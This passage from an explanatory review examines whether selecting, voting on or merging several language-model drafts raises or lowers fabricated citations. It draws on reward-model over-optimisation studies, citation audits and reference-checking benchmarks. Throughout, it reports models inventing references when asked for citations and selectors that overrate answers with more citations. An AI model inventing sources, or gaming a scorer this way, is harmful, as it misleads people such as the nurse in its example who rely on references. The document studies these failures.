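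A much larger benchmark supports the idea that models react to the mere presence of a citation. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real, fabricated or no citations, in 220,564 prompts. Both kinds of citation raised the models' hallucination rates, while the prestige of the journal made a negligible difference. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. A model that responds wrongly to a true claim may have become too suspicious of it, which is a somewhat different error from the one that matters for selection. The benchmark also tests responses to single claims rather than choices between answers.

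### More candidates and more reward models

A larger pool makes a biased selector more harmful, because the pool is more likely to contain the kind of answer the selector overrates. At the extreme, a selector that always prefers a fabricated answer returns one unless every draft is clean. If each of N drafts independently has a probability f of being fabricated, the selector's fabrication rate is 1 − (1−f)^N. At f = 0.30, this is 51% for two drafts, 76% for four and 94% for eight. With a perfect selector, extra drafts would lower the rate instead.

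A weaker preference raises fabrication less. Suppose the selector is 1.5 times as likely to choose any given draft with a fabrication as any given clean one, so its discrimination rate is 0.4. At f = 0.30, its fabrication rate is 34% with two candidates and stays below about 39% however many drafts the system generates.

Researchers call the general problem *over-optimisation*. Stronger selection for a high score more often picks answers that the scorer overrates, and real quality can eventually fall while the score keeps rising. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by building many reward models from the same data. For each of three tasks and each model size, they took five models that differed only in the random seed of their first stage of training, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models.

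The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, writing summaries and acting as a helpful assistant, two reward models with different first-stage seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Each reward model also scored its own winners much higher than the other reward models scored those same answers. Part of a winning answer's score therefore came from quirks of the reward model that chose it.

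If reward models have different quirks, combining several should reduce them. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time, using the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises answers that the reward models disagree about. The combinations were more robust than single reward models, especially when the members came from different first-stage seeds, but sometimes all five made the same mistake. Assistants trained against these rewards overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers wrote summaries that were too long.

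The preference for references over gaps is likely to be a shared mistake of this kind. If the raters didn't check references, every reward model trained on their choices will make the same mistake, and the models won't show any disagreement to penalise. A different training target might help, since summarisers trained for consistency with a source text instead wrote summaries that were too short, which at least leaves less room for invention. All these results concern reward scores and writing habits, and Eisenstein and colleagues didn't count invented facts or sources.

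### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi did count fabricated citations, using 900 questions about US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third concern well-known sources, a third concern real but rarely cited ones, and a third have no correct source. Twelve model versions answered every question. Three were base models, and the other nine were versions of those models that developers had *post-trained*, meaning trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before asking the models any questions.

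Each model answered under four different prompts:

- The neutral prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt asked for at least two academic citations.
- The uncertainty prompt told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.
- The length prompt asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software checked each citation against databases, and a language model with web search rechecked every citation the databases hadn't confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it cited nothing. Citing a real work with the wrong year didn't count as fabrication.

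Asking post-trained models for citations raised the estimated share of their answers that contained a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the increase. Naboulsi corrected these figures after finding that the databases had wrongly confirmed some citations. Under the original procedure, the share rose from 31.7% to 57.2%.

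In the three base models, by contrast, fabrication fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi added three more model versions, the result for post-trained models hardly changed, but the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 47.8% of its answers to the neutral prompt and 71.7% when asked for citations. The contrast between base and post-trained models is therefore less reliable than the increase in post-trained ones.

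This experiment involved no selector, but its results bear on the candidates a selector would receive. A system that needs references will usually ask for them. If 74% of the answers then contain a fabrication, a selector with a discrimination rate of 0.7 that chooses between two independent answers will remove only about a tenth of the fabrications. The uncertainty prompt cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9% across all twelve models. Some drafts from such a prompt would have honest gaps, which a selector might mark down.

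Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". A model that follows instructions well will supply citations when someone asks for them, and will invent some if it can't check them, even if training never rewarded invention. Distinguishing this explanation from one based on reward would require changing the reward during training, which the study didn't do.

Two other results weaken the reward explanation. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about real but obscure sources, where invention seemed most likely, but it didn't. Most of the increase from post-training had also appeared by the end of its first stage, in which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. The study tested no closed commercial models, and its automated judge caught 78% of the fabrications in a sample of citations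 labelled by a single person. Naboulsi therefore considers the direction and size of the differences more reliable than the rates themselves.

### A preference for more citations

Another experiment in the study tested which answers a crude selector would pick. Naboulsi built a simple statistical model that scored an answer on four features: the number of citations, how conventional their format was, and how plausible the author names and the journals or other venues looked. It had no information about whether the sources existed. After training on answers from one set of models, it compared 3,600 pairs from another set, OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final post-trained version. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 85.8% of pairs.

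The preference fell to 78.8% among pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one, and to 51.6% among the 904 pairs with equal counts. Naboulsi added the second comparison after noticing that the registered first one still included pairs with one citation on one side and none on the other. Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewarded the number of citations, not how plausible they looked.

The evidence for an effect of quantity is good, but the evidence against an effect of appearance is weak. Of the 904 pairs, 856 were ties, and each tie counted as half a win for each side. The scorer chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48. The OLMo base model cited a source in only 5.3% of its answers across the study, so in most of the ties probably neither answer had a citation whose appearance could matter. A proper test of appearance would need many pairs in which both answers cite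 the same number of sources.

This scorer also differs from a real selector. Half its training data came from post-trained models and half from base models, so it seems to have learned what distinguishes the two, which may not be what people or judges prefer. A real selector usually chooses between answers from models that have all had post-training. The experiment shows that a selector that counted citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but it does not show that selectors in use count citations.

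If a selector rewards quantity, it can raise fabrication considerably without rewarding fabrication itself. Suppose a model invents 25% of its citations, independently of one another. An answer with 4 citations has a 68% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.75⁴), and an answer with 12 has a 97% chance (1 − 0.75¹²). When exactly one of two such answers contains an invention, it is the longer one 93% of the time, so a selector that always picks the longer answer has a discrimination rate of 0.07. In practice, inventions probably cluster on topics the model knows little about, which would lower the 68% and 97% figures and bring them closer together.

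Generating more candidates makes this worse. Suppose 25% of references are invented, and one draft in ten has 12 references while the rest have 4. A random draft contains 1.2 invented references on average. A selector that picks the longest list from 16 drafts gets one with 12 references 81% of the time, which raises the average to 2.6. The nurse also gets more real references, so she may be better off if she checks them all. If she picks one reference at random and trusts it, her risk is still 25%. If she copies the whole list into a report, she will usually copy more invented references.

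## The view that the candidate pool and the combining rule decide

People who expect selection to lower fabrication and people who expect it to raise fabrication disagree about which drafts a selector prefers. Others think both can be right, because the result also depends on which drafts the selector receives and what the system does with them.

The strongest case for this view is that a selector's preferences sometimes make no difference at all. Suppose three drafts answer the nurse's question. Each cites the same two real trials and one paper that the model invented, and the three invented papers are different. The combining rule then determines what she sees:

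- Picking any draft gives her two real papers and one invented paper, however good the judge is.
- Voting on whole drafts gives the same result, since all three have the same fault.
- Merging the drafts and keeping every reference gives her two real papers and three invented ones.
- Merging the drafts and keeping only the references that at least two of them share gives her the two real papers and nothing else.

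### The selection-bottleneck model

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, express part of this view as a formula. Let M be the average quality of a draft picked at random from the pool, and O the average quality of the draft an oracle would pick. If a selector returns drafts of average quality Q, its *selector quality* is

s = (Q − M)/(O − M).

A selector that picks at random has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. Rearranging gives

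Q = sO + (1−s)M.

This equation follows from the definition of s, though Maryanskyy and colleagues present it as an assumption. The important assumption is that a selector has roughly the same s in different pools. Otherwise, a value measured on one pool can't predict the result on another.

The formula shows when a pool of different models is worth having. If the best single model has quality B, selection beats it only when s is above the threshold

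s* = (B − M)/(O − M).

To apply this to fabrication, we can measure quality as the share of answers that are clean, meaning free of fabrication. Suppose one model's answers are clean 70% of the time and another's 50% of the time, independently. Then B is 0.70 and M is 0.60. Both models fabricate 15% of the time, so the pool contains a clean answer the other 85% of the time, and O is 0.85. The threshold for s is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. A selector with s = 0.6 returns a clean answer 75% of the time, which beats the better model. A selector with s = 0.2 returns one 65% of the time, which is better than picking at random but worse than using the better model alone.

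With two drafts, s equals 2a − 1, where a is the discrimination rate, so the threshold of 0.4 for s corresponds to a discrimination rate of 0.7. Any selector that prefers fabricated answers has a negative s. If a is 0.4, for example, s is −0.2 and only 55% of the returned answers are clean. If readers enjoy long reference lists and don't check them, the same selector could have an s close to 1 when quality means reader preference and below zero when it means freedom from fabrication. A selector can thus have a negative s without blending answers, although Maryanskyy and colleagues expect negative values only from rules that damage answers by blending them.

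Their model also assumes that copies of one model write such similar drafts that O is about equal to M, so choosing among them cannot help. That assumption is doubtful for accuracy, because in tests by Xu and colleagues, a small Llama model became much more accurate when a reward model chose among the Llama model's solutions.

### Picking, voting and merging on the same tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the model on 42 tasks, which ranged from debugging code to summarising reports and writing fiction. In three of the experiment's five arms, the pool contained one answer each from Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only the combining rule changed:

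- For judge selection, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model compared the answers in pairs, and the system returned the overall favourite.
- For voting, each of the three answering models voted for one of the answers.
- For synthesis, Claude Sonnet wrote a new answer that blended all three.

The remaining two arms used the same judges but changed the candidate pool. One used three answers from Claude Opus, and the other replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a weaker model. The three judges then compared each arm's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well. Because these judges had also done the selecting, Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the comparison with two judges that hadn't.

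| Pool and rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team with Claude Haiku, judge selection | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Three strong models, judge selection | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three Claude Opus answers, judge selection | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Three strong models, voting | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three strong models, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

Judge selection, voting and synthesis all used drafts from the same three models, so the large differences between them come from the combining rule. Maryanskyy and colleagues advise system builders to select an answer rather than synthesise one.

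The effects are probably smaller than the original win rates suggest. Judge selection from the three strong models still beat identical models, voting and synthesis under independent judges, but its lead shrank by 53–67%. The independent judges also called many comparisons ties, 76.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50.3% for GLM-5. The original judges disagreed about how much selection helped. The selected answers had a win rate of 0.958 when Claude Sonnet judged them and 0.595 when the DeepSeek model did.

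The threshold refers to the best single model, so the baseline is also weak for testing it. Maryanskyy and colleagues compared every arm with Claude Opus and acknowledge that another model in the pool might have been harder to beat. If the judges simply prefer GPT-5.4's answers, using GPT-5.4 alone could have achieved much of the same gain.

For fabrication, the experiment's most important limitation is that it measured which answers judges preferred, and nobody checked whether the facts or sources in those answers were real. The arm with Claude Haiku had the highest win rate, a result that Maryanskyy and colleagues label exploratory because they hadn't planned the comparison in advance. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also had the largest share of unmatched citations in Naser's audit. Adding a model like that may produce answers that judges prefer while putting more invented references into the pool.

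### Evidence that merging can beat picking

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that merging candidate answers worked better than picking one. Their paper, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, describes a system in which several models write drafts and another model, the *aggregator*, merges them into a new answer. The system can repeat this in layers. The aggregator's prompt includes a warning that some drafts may be biased or incorrect.

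Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. A GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is corrected for length. They asked Qwen1.5-110B either to merge the six drafts or to pick one, and merging did significantly better. Maryanskyy and colleagues write that neither this work nor its successor varied the combining rule, but the comparison between merging and picking does vary it.

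A single round of merging scored 61.3%, while the best of the six models scored 51.3% alone, so repeated rounds can't fully explain the system's success, though Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest they do. Their model's assumption that synthesis is equivalent to picking at random can't be right either, because synthesis would then have scored near the six models' average. Their own synthesis arm may have done badly because Claude Sonnet is poor at merging answers from models as strong as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

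The choice of aggregator matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues had different aggregators merge drafts from the same six models. They also tried each model as the source of the drafts, with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for five of the six models.

| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As source of drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
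| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% |

WizardLM gave better answers than Qwen1.5-110B but scored more than eight points lower as an aggregator. With six drafts to draw on, it did barely better than it had alone. The model that gives the best answers may therefore not be the best one to merge drafts.

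The merged answers also scored higher for factuality than Qwen1.5-110B's own answers on FLASK, a test that scores 12 skills separately, though they were slightly wordier. A factuality score is a closer measure of fabrication than a win rate, but it isn't a count of invented facts.

Wang and colleagues argue that drafts from different models help more than repeated drafts from one. They compared the mixed pool's 61.3% with 56.7% from six drafts by a single model. That model was probably Qwen1.5-110B, which has the same score in the table. But drafts from WizardLM scored 63.8%, higher than the mixed pool.

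Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, directly compared merging several drafts from the best available model, a method they call Self-MoA, with merging drafts from different models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, merging six drafts from WizardLM gave a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for drafts from six different models. Qwen1.5-110B merged the drafts in both cases.

They also measured accuracy, using three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. They tried 13 mixed teams, each producing six drafts. The table compares these teams with Self-MoA when the same model merges all the drafts.

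| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model, no merging | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixed teams | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

In code and mathematics, every mixed team was less accurate than asking the specialist once. In mathematics, even Self-MoA was less accurate than the specialist until the specialist also did the merging, which raised accuracy to 69.8%. Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments on the trade-off between the quality and variety of drafts. Both helped, but quality mattered more, and mixing in other models usually lowers the average quality. However, Self-MoA requires knowing which model is best for the task, and its accuracy advantage came from choosing a different model for each subject.

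*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) may look like further evidence for picking over merging. It collected drafts from five small models for each of 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best draft. Two alternatives had GPT-4o-mini rank the drafts or score them against a rubric, and a third had models debate the drafts before GPT-4o chose a winner. The baseline had a win rate of 82.5%, and the debate came next with 13.8%.

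However, all four methods return one of the drafts unchanged, so the study compares ways of selecting a draft and doesn't directly test Kaushal and Singh's suggestion that deliberation loses information when models synthesise several outputs. GPT-4o also judged the final contest, so it was often deciding whether it still preferred the draft it had picked. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins. The result suggests that the way a system asks for a choice affects the choice, but the size of the effect is hard to trust because GPT-4o was often judging its own picks.

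A system can also merge answers first and pick afterwards. *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from 15 open-weight models. For each question, the system checks how the models did on similar questions and collects answers from the most promising models. An aggregator merges several different subsets of those answers, and the system returns one of the merged versions. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 76.8%. Choosing the best of the 15 models separately for each benchmark would have given 73.9%, while Self-MoA scored 72.2%, Mixture-of-Agents 70.5% and majority voting 65.4%.

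Tang and colleagues chose their aggregator for its ability to follow instructions, which fits the finding that answering and merging are different skills. The final selection favours merged answers that resemble one another and are predictable to a language model. This works well on benchmarks with correct answers, but neither criterion involves checking sources. If several merged answers shared an invented reference, it would probably make them more likely to be chosen.

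All these systems also use more computing than a single answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single models and groups of models the same total number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required several connected facts. With 500 tokens, a single model was right 39% of the time on average, compared with about 31% for a judge choosing among several shorter attempts. Single models matched or beat the groups at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

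Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Messages that a model writes from its context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does, so if a single model uses its context perfectly, dividing the work can only lose information. The argument doesn't rule out gains from a model with different training data or from a look-up, since these add information.

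### Questions on which every model fails

The formula for selector quality depends heavily on O, and O depends on how often the pool contains a good answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for up to 67 models. A rule that returns one model's answer is wrong whenever every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate. It can therefore beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

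| Questions | Models | Best single model | Perfect selector | Co-failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

The co-failure rates are 5.2% in mathematics and 7.9% in programming. These rates are based on few questions, but are far higher than independent errors would produce. If 67 models each failed on half the questions independently, they would all fail together on about one in 10²⁰ questions.

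The format of the question also affects the co-failure rate. Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and had a panel of five language models grade the replies. Without the options, every model tested was wrong on the same 10 questions, a co-failure rate of 12.7%. When options are given, some model will often guess correctly. An invented reference almost never happens to exist, so free-response questions are the better guide to citations. The low co-failure rate that Manrique and colleagues found also came from multiple-choice questions, and the rate for open questions about law may well be higher.

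For fabrication, the corresponding limit is the share of questions on which every draft contains a fabrication. This replaces f^N, the limit for independent drafts, and the difference can be large. Suppose 10% of questions make every draft contain a fabrication, perhaps because nobody has studied them. On the remaining questions, each draft has a 22.2% chance of containing one, independently, which keeps the overall rate at 30%. Even a perfect selector would then return these shares of fabricated answers:

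| Drafts | All fabrications independent | 10% of questions affect every draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 8 | less than 0.01% | 10.0% |

Shared failures also make the best single model harder to beat. In the example with one model that is clean 70% of the time and another that is clean 50%, suppose both fabricate on the same 25% of questions instead of 15%. O falls from 0.85 to 0.75, and the threshold s* rises from 0.4 to 0.67. The selector now needs a discrimination rate of 0.83, up from 0.7.

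The usual measure of shared failure is the correlation between two models' errors, but Chen shows that pairwise correlations can't determine β for three or more models. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time in two different ways. In the first case, either one model or all three are wrong on each question, and the four possible combinations are equally common. In the second, either none or exactly two are wrong, again with equally common combinations. Any two models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. On the mathematics questions, a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2%.

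These results measure accuracy, and the limit on accuracy can differ from the limit on fabrication. A draft that says "I found no trial in night workers" contains no fabrication, even if it fails to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half the prompts in the tests by Topaz and colleagues, so including a model like it could keep a draft free of fabrication in the pool on many questions that no model can answer. That would lower fabrication only if the combining rule returned that draft.

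A rule may also fall well short of a high limit. Chen compared a majority vote with the best single member for every possible team of three from 15 models. On a hard set of multiple-choice questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. A judge can avoid that problem, but it may become less reliable when few of the drafts are correct. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation that mixing models does harm mainly by bringing in weaker ones.

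Chen's limit doesn't apply to synthesis, because a merged answer doesn't have to match any draft. In the example with three invented papers, every draft contains a fabrication, but keeping only the shared references removes them all. But an aggregator that keeps every reference produces a fabricated answer whenever any draft contains a fabrication, which is as bad as always picking a fabricated draft when there is one. An aggregator can also add fabrications of its own. The result therefore depends largely on how the aggregator treats each reference, and some rules control this by merging claim by claim.

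### Outputs that no single prompt can reach

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, analyse when combining drafts can produce an output that no single prompt could. They consider copies of one model that receive different prompts. They represent each output as a list of numbers measuring how much of each characteristic it has, including undesirable ones such as hallucination. A system's designer may fail to get the desired output because the model cannot produce it or because no prompt describes it precisely enough.

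Their simplest example has an output (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₃ is something desirable and x₁ and x₂ are undesirable. We can think of x₃ as real references and of x₁ and x₂ as two sets of invented ones. The model's limitation is

x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂,

which means that it can't supply real references without at least as many invented ones. One prompt produces (1, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1). If the system keeps only what the two outputs have in common, by taking the smaller number in each position, it gets (0, 0, 1). This output has no invented references, and the model couldn't have produced it from any prompt. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this *feasibility expansion*.

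In this model, only a combining rule that discards material can lower fabrication below what the language model can achieve with a single prompt. Picking one draft can't, because a single prompt produced that draft. Adding the drafts together can't either, because if each draft contains at least as many invented references as real ones, so does any weighted sum of them.

Adding drafts can still overcome the limits of prompting. Suppose the nurse wants a list split equally between zinc trials and studies of night work. If she asks for both topics at once, the model may return papers that touch on both, because each partly satisfies both requests. She can instead ask for each topic separately and join the results. This is *support expansion*, in which the combined output has characteristics that an individual draft lacks.

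The remaining mechanism, *binding set contraction*, applies when the model can produce a clean output but no prompt gets it to. Suppose the limitation is now x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃, so that invented references can't outnumber real ones. The model can produce (0, 0, 1), but if inventing references satisfies the prompt more easily than finding real ones, it will invent as many as the limitation allows. Two prompts might again produce (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and keeping only what they share again gives (0, 0, 1).

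Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining drafts can reach new outputs only through at least one of feasibility expansion, support expansion and binding set contraction. Feasibility expansion is enough by itself, but the other two are enough only in stronger forms. They suggest intersecting several reference lists to reduce hallucinations, but the goal of their experiment with reference lists was a particular balance of topics, so it doesn't show how well intersection reduces hallucinations.

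The intersection in the example contains no invented references because the two prompts led to different inventions. If both had produced (1, 0, 1), the intersection would be the same, and the invented references would remain. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may well invent the same plausible title. Intersection also discards real papers that appear in only one draft. If the nurse's drafts cite different real trials, she could end up with no references.

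## Whether a judge can tell a real citation from an invented one

Much of the disagreement about selection is over r, how often a judge prefers a real reference to an invented one. r should be high if checking is easier than writing, and close to one half if judges go only by how well an answer reads. In the earlier example with gaps, selection neither raised nor lowered fabrication at r = 0.7.

Few studies measure r directly, because most tests show the judge one reference at a time and ask whether it is real. Suppose the judge flags an invented reference with probability d and a real one with probability q. Given one of each, it picks the unflagged one, and it picks at random if it flags both or neither. If the flags are independent,

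r = ½ + (d − q)/2.

This is also the judge's accuracy on a test in which half the references are invented. A judge that flags everything catches every invention, but its d and q are both 1, so r is one half. The formula gives r for a selector that looks only at references. Real selectors also weigh relevance, completeness and length, so their r may be lower.

### Choosing between answers from the text alone

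Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared which answers to scientific questions people and model judges preferred. They used 12,249 pairs of answers from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. Researchers, who could open the cited sources, had already picked the better answer in each pair. Four open-weight models then chose from the text alone. A regression estimated how each citation feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for the length and content of the answers.

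Some ResearchQA answers had a numbered marker in the text with no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry with no marker. When people chose, an increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. For the four judges, the estimates ranged from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.2, and none was statistically significant. With only 169 pairs, the human figure could plausibly be from 3 to 17 points, but the judges' confidence intervals all exclude a penalty of more than 6 points. Spotting a mismatch doesn't require opening a source, so the judges' lack of access to sources doesn't explain the difference.

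Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer without changing its text, and the judges' preference for that answer fell. Changing the years to future years or wrong past years, or shuffling the words within each title, lowered it by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links between references, so that each title had another paper's link, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges.

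These reactions don't show that judges can detect invented references. A shuffled title isn't grammatical, and a wrong year may clash with the topic or with what the judge remembers of the paper. A reference that a model invents has neither fault, because the model wrote the title, authors and year to go together. Of the four changes, swapping the links is most like inventing a reference, since every title and link still looks normal and only the pairing is wrong. The judges noticed this change least.

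Judges often still preferred an answer after its cited titles had been shuffled into nonsense. Among answers that a judge had originally preferred in both presentation orders, the shuffling changed its choice in at least one order for only 36–46%. Wrong past years also lowered preference more than impossible future years did, for every judge. A judge checking whether the references could exist should have shown the opposite pattern. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges' preferences depend on whether citations are valid.

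The study is evidence against a general preference for long reference lists. On SciArena, increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four judges trained as a reward model, and by 2.1 points with Llama. It had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. So, unlike Naboulsi's crude scorer, these judges didn't favour answers with more citations.

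An invented reference could still help an answer win by adding a source. All four judges preferred SciArena answers that spread their citations over more sources, by 5 to 8 points, and three also preferred longer answers, by 9 to 11 points. These are correlations, and probably few of the sources were invented, because the SciArena answers drew on retrieved documents.

### Checking references from memory

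A judge may do better when its only task is to check references. *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for this task, has 2,526 computer science references. The real ones come mostly from papers at large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the bad ones are real references that the researchers altered, and others are entirely invented. The table shows how five judges did on one part of the benchmark without search, with r calculated from the formula above.

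| Judge | Bad references flagged (d) | Real references flagged (q) | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.60 |

Of the five models, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught the most bad references but would make the worst selector, because it also flagged most of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would choose equally well between two references, although GPT-5.1 flagged real papers eight times as often as Gemini did. In the example where selection broke even at 0.7, Claude Opus 4.7 would clearly lower fabrication, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would barely change it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would raise it.

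Text-only judges can therefore do better than the reactions to damaged lists suggest. GPT-5.1 caught at least 74% of the realistic but wholly invented entries, which implies an r of at least 0.66 on them. It did worst on real papers listed with another paper's authors and on titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, because spotting these requires exact knowledge of the paper. Some of the other bad entries, such as a real paper with the wrong conference, are errors rather than fabrications under the definition used here, so the table measures slightly more than the ability to spot inventions.

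The judges probably rely on whether a paper is familiar. When the researchers tested references to papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the real ones as invented. Even if it had caught every invention, its r on these papers could not have exceeded 0.62. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, but those models have the latest training data, which may include more of these papers. A judge could make the same mistake on the nurse's question if the only real trial in her field is obscure.

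Longer reference lists also make the choice harder. Suppose two drafts cite four papers each, and one of the eight is invented. A judge with Claude Opus 4.7's rates that chooses the draft with fewer flagged references would pick the clean one about 76% of the time instead of 88%, assuming its flags are independent. The rate drops because false alarms on the seven real papers can outweigh the one correct flag. The judge also has to be looking for bad references. *HALLMARK* asked for a verdict on each reference, whereas Hou and colleagues asked for the better answer and listed the use of citations among several criteria.

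### Reading the writer's internal states

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*. The hidden states produced while writing a draft may contain information that the draft leaves out. Naboulsi tested whether a *probe*, a simple statistical model trained to make predictions from these numbers, could separate real from invented citations in answers by Tülu 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

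The probe was scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen invented citation a higher fabrication score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. AUROC is the same kind of quantity as r, except that the two citations it compares usually come from different questions.

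One probe was trained on 2,294 citations that the pipeline had labelled real or fabricated. It scored 0.886 on 2,293 citations from other questions. The second probe was trained on about 4,000 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It scored 0.947 on new statements of that kind but 0.434 on citations. When Naboulsi retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its scores on citations ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, so 0.434 is within the range expected by chance.

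If the model had a single internal signal for "this is false" that covered citations, the second probe should have worked. The successful probe must have picked up something more specific. It could be a sign that the model was recalling a title instead of composing one, or a feature of the question.

Naboulsi tried to rule out question difficulty as an explanation, measuring it by how often a related base model had cited anything in its four answers to the same question. A probe for this measure scored only 0.522 at separating real from invented citations. The check is fairly coarse, since four answers allow only five levels of difficulty. It also wouldn't catch a probe that recognised questions with no correct source, where nearly every specific citation is invented. The citation probe scored 0.895 on the hard questions, but that group mixes questions with an obscure source and questions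 with none. A stricter test would compare real and invented citations in answers to the same question, as a selector has to.

The result shows that the hidden states contain information that correlates with fabrication. It doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake, or that it uses this information when it writes. Naboulsi explicitly rules out the claim about knowledge. The experiment used a compressed copy of an 8-billion-parameter model because the planned 70-billion-parameter model didn't fit on the available hardware.

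Most selectors couldn't use such a probe. A judge that receives four drafts as text has no access to the hidden states behind them, and companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide those states. A developer running open-weight models could train a probe, but would need labelled citations and probably a separate probe for each model.

### Judges that can search

Looking a reference up should help with obscure papers, but a database can only confirm the papers it contains. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 did only slightly better with up to five look-ups per reference than it did without any:

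| Method | Bad references flagged (d) | Real references flagged (q) | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 with look-ups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 0.74 |
| Rule-based checker, then GPT-5.1 | 97.4% | 3.9% | 0.97 |

With look-ups, GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same, and its false alarms rose to about 3.4 times their earlier rate. In the last row, a program with fixed rules compares each reference with database records and passes only the uncertain cases to GPT-5.1. The researchers developed the program and the benchmark together, so they treat 0.97 as an upper bound.

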